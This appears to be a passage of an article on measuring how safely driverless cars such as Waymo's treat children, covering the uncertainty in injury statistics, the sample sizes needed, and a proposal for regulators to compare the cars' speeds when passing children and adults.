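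Waymo could rule this out by publishing the ages of six or seven injured people, presumably including the girl in Santa Monica. If she was the only child, and human drivers would have injured nine children, the true reduction in injuries to children would be between 40% and nearly 100%. If there were three children, the reduction could be as low as 6%. Both estimates would be imprecise, but either would be more informative about children than the 93% figure.

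The estimate will improve slowly as the fleet grows. To show with reasonable confidence that its cars injure children at less than half the human rate, a developer whose cars had injured no children would need to cover the distance in which human drivers would injure seven or eight. If its cars had injured three, it would need to cover the distance in which human drivers would injure about 18. A smaller company might take years to drive that far, and its cars would encounter children during that time.

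### Measuring how fast the cars pass children

A developer's cars already record their speed every time they pass a child, so the developer can check how carefully they drive without waiting for injuries. A regulator could ask for those speeds, along with the speeds at which the same cars passed adults on the same streets at similar times of day. This would be the same comparison as in the matched track test, but with real people instead of dummies.

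It would need surprisingly little data. For two separate groups of passes, the number needed in each group is about twice what the earlier formula gives, or

n = 15.7·s²/d²

where s is now the standard deviation of the speeds themselves and d is as before. If speeds vary by 5 mph from one pass to the next, about 400 passes by children and 400 by adults would reveal an average difference of 1 mph. A fleet of nearly 3,000 cars could probably collect that many in a day.

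The main weakness is that the records would include only the children whom the software recognised. If a car mistook a child for an adult and passed at full speed, the records would show that it had passed an adult, which would make the car look more careful around children than it was. The regulator could correct for this by having people label a random sample of the video. As in the track tests, the regulator would also need to count failures, such as passes above 15 mph.

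Streets with the most children often have lower speed limits. If a car slows to 15 mph because of a sign, the regulator learns nothing about how it responds to children. The regulator can learn more just beyond the end of a school zone, where the lower limit no longer applies but children may still be around. NHTSA has already asked Waymo how many times each of its cars has driven through a school zone. It could also ask how fast the cars were going in the first 50 metres after leaving one when children were in view.
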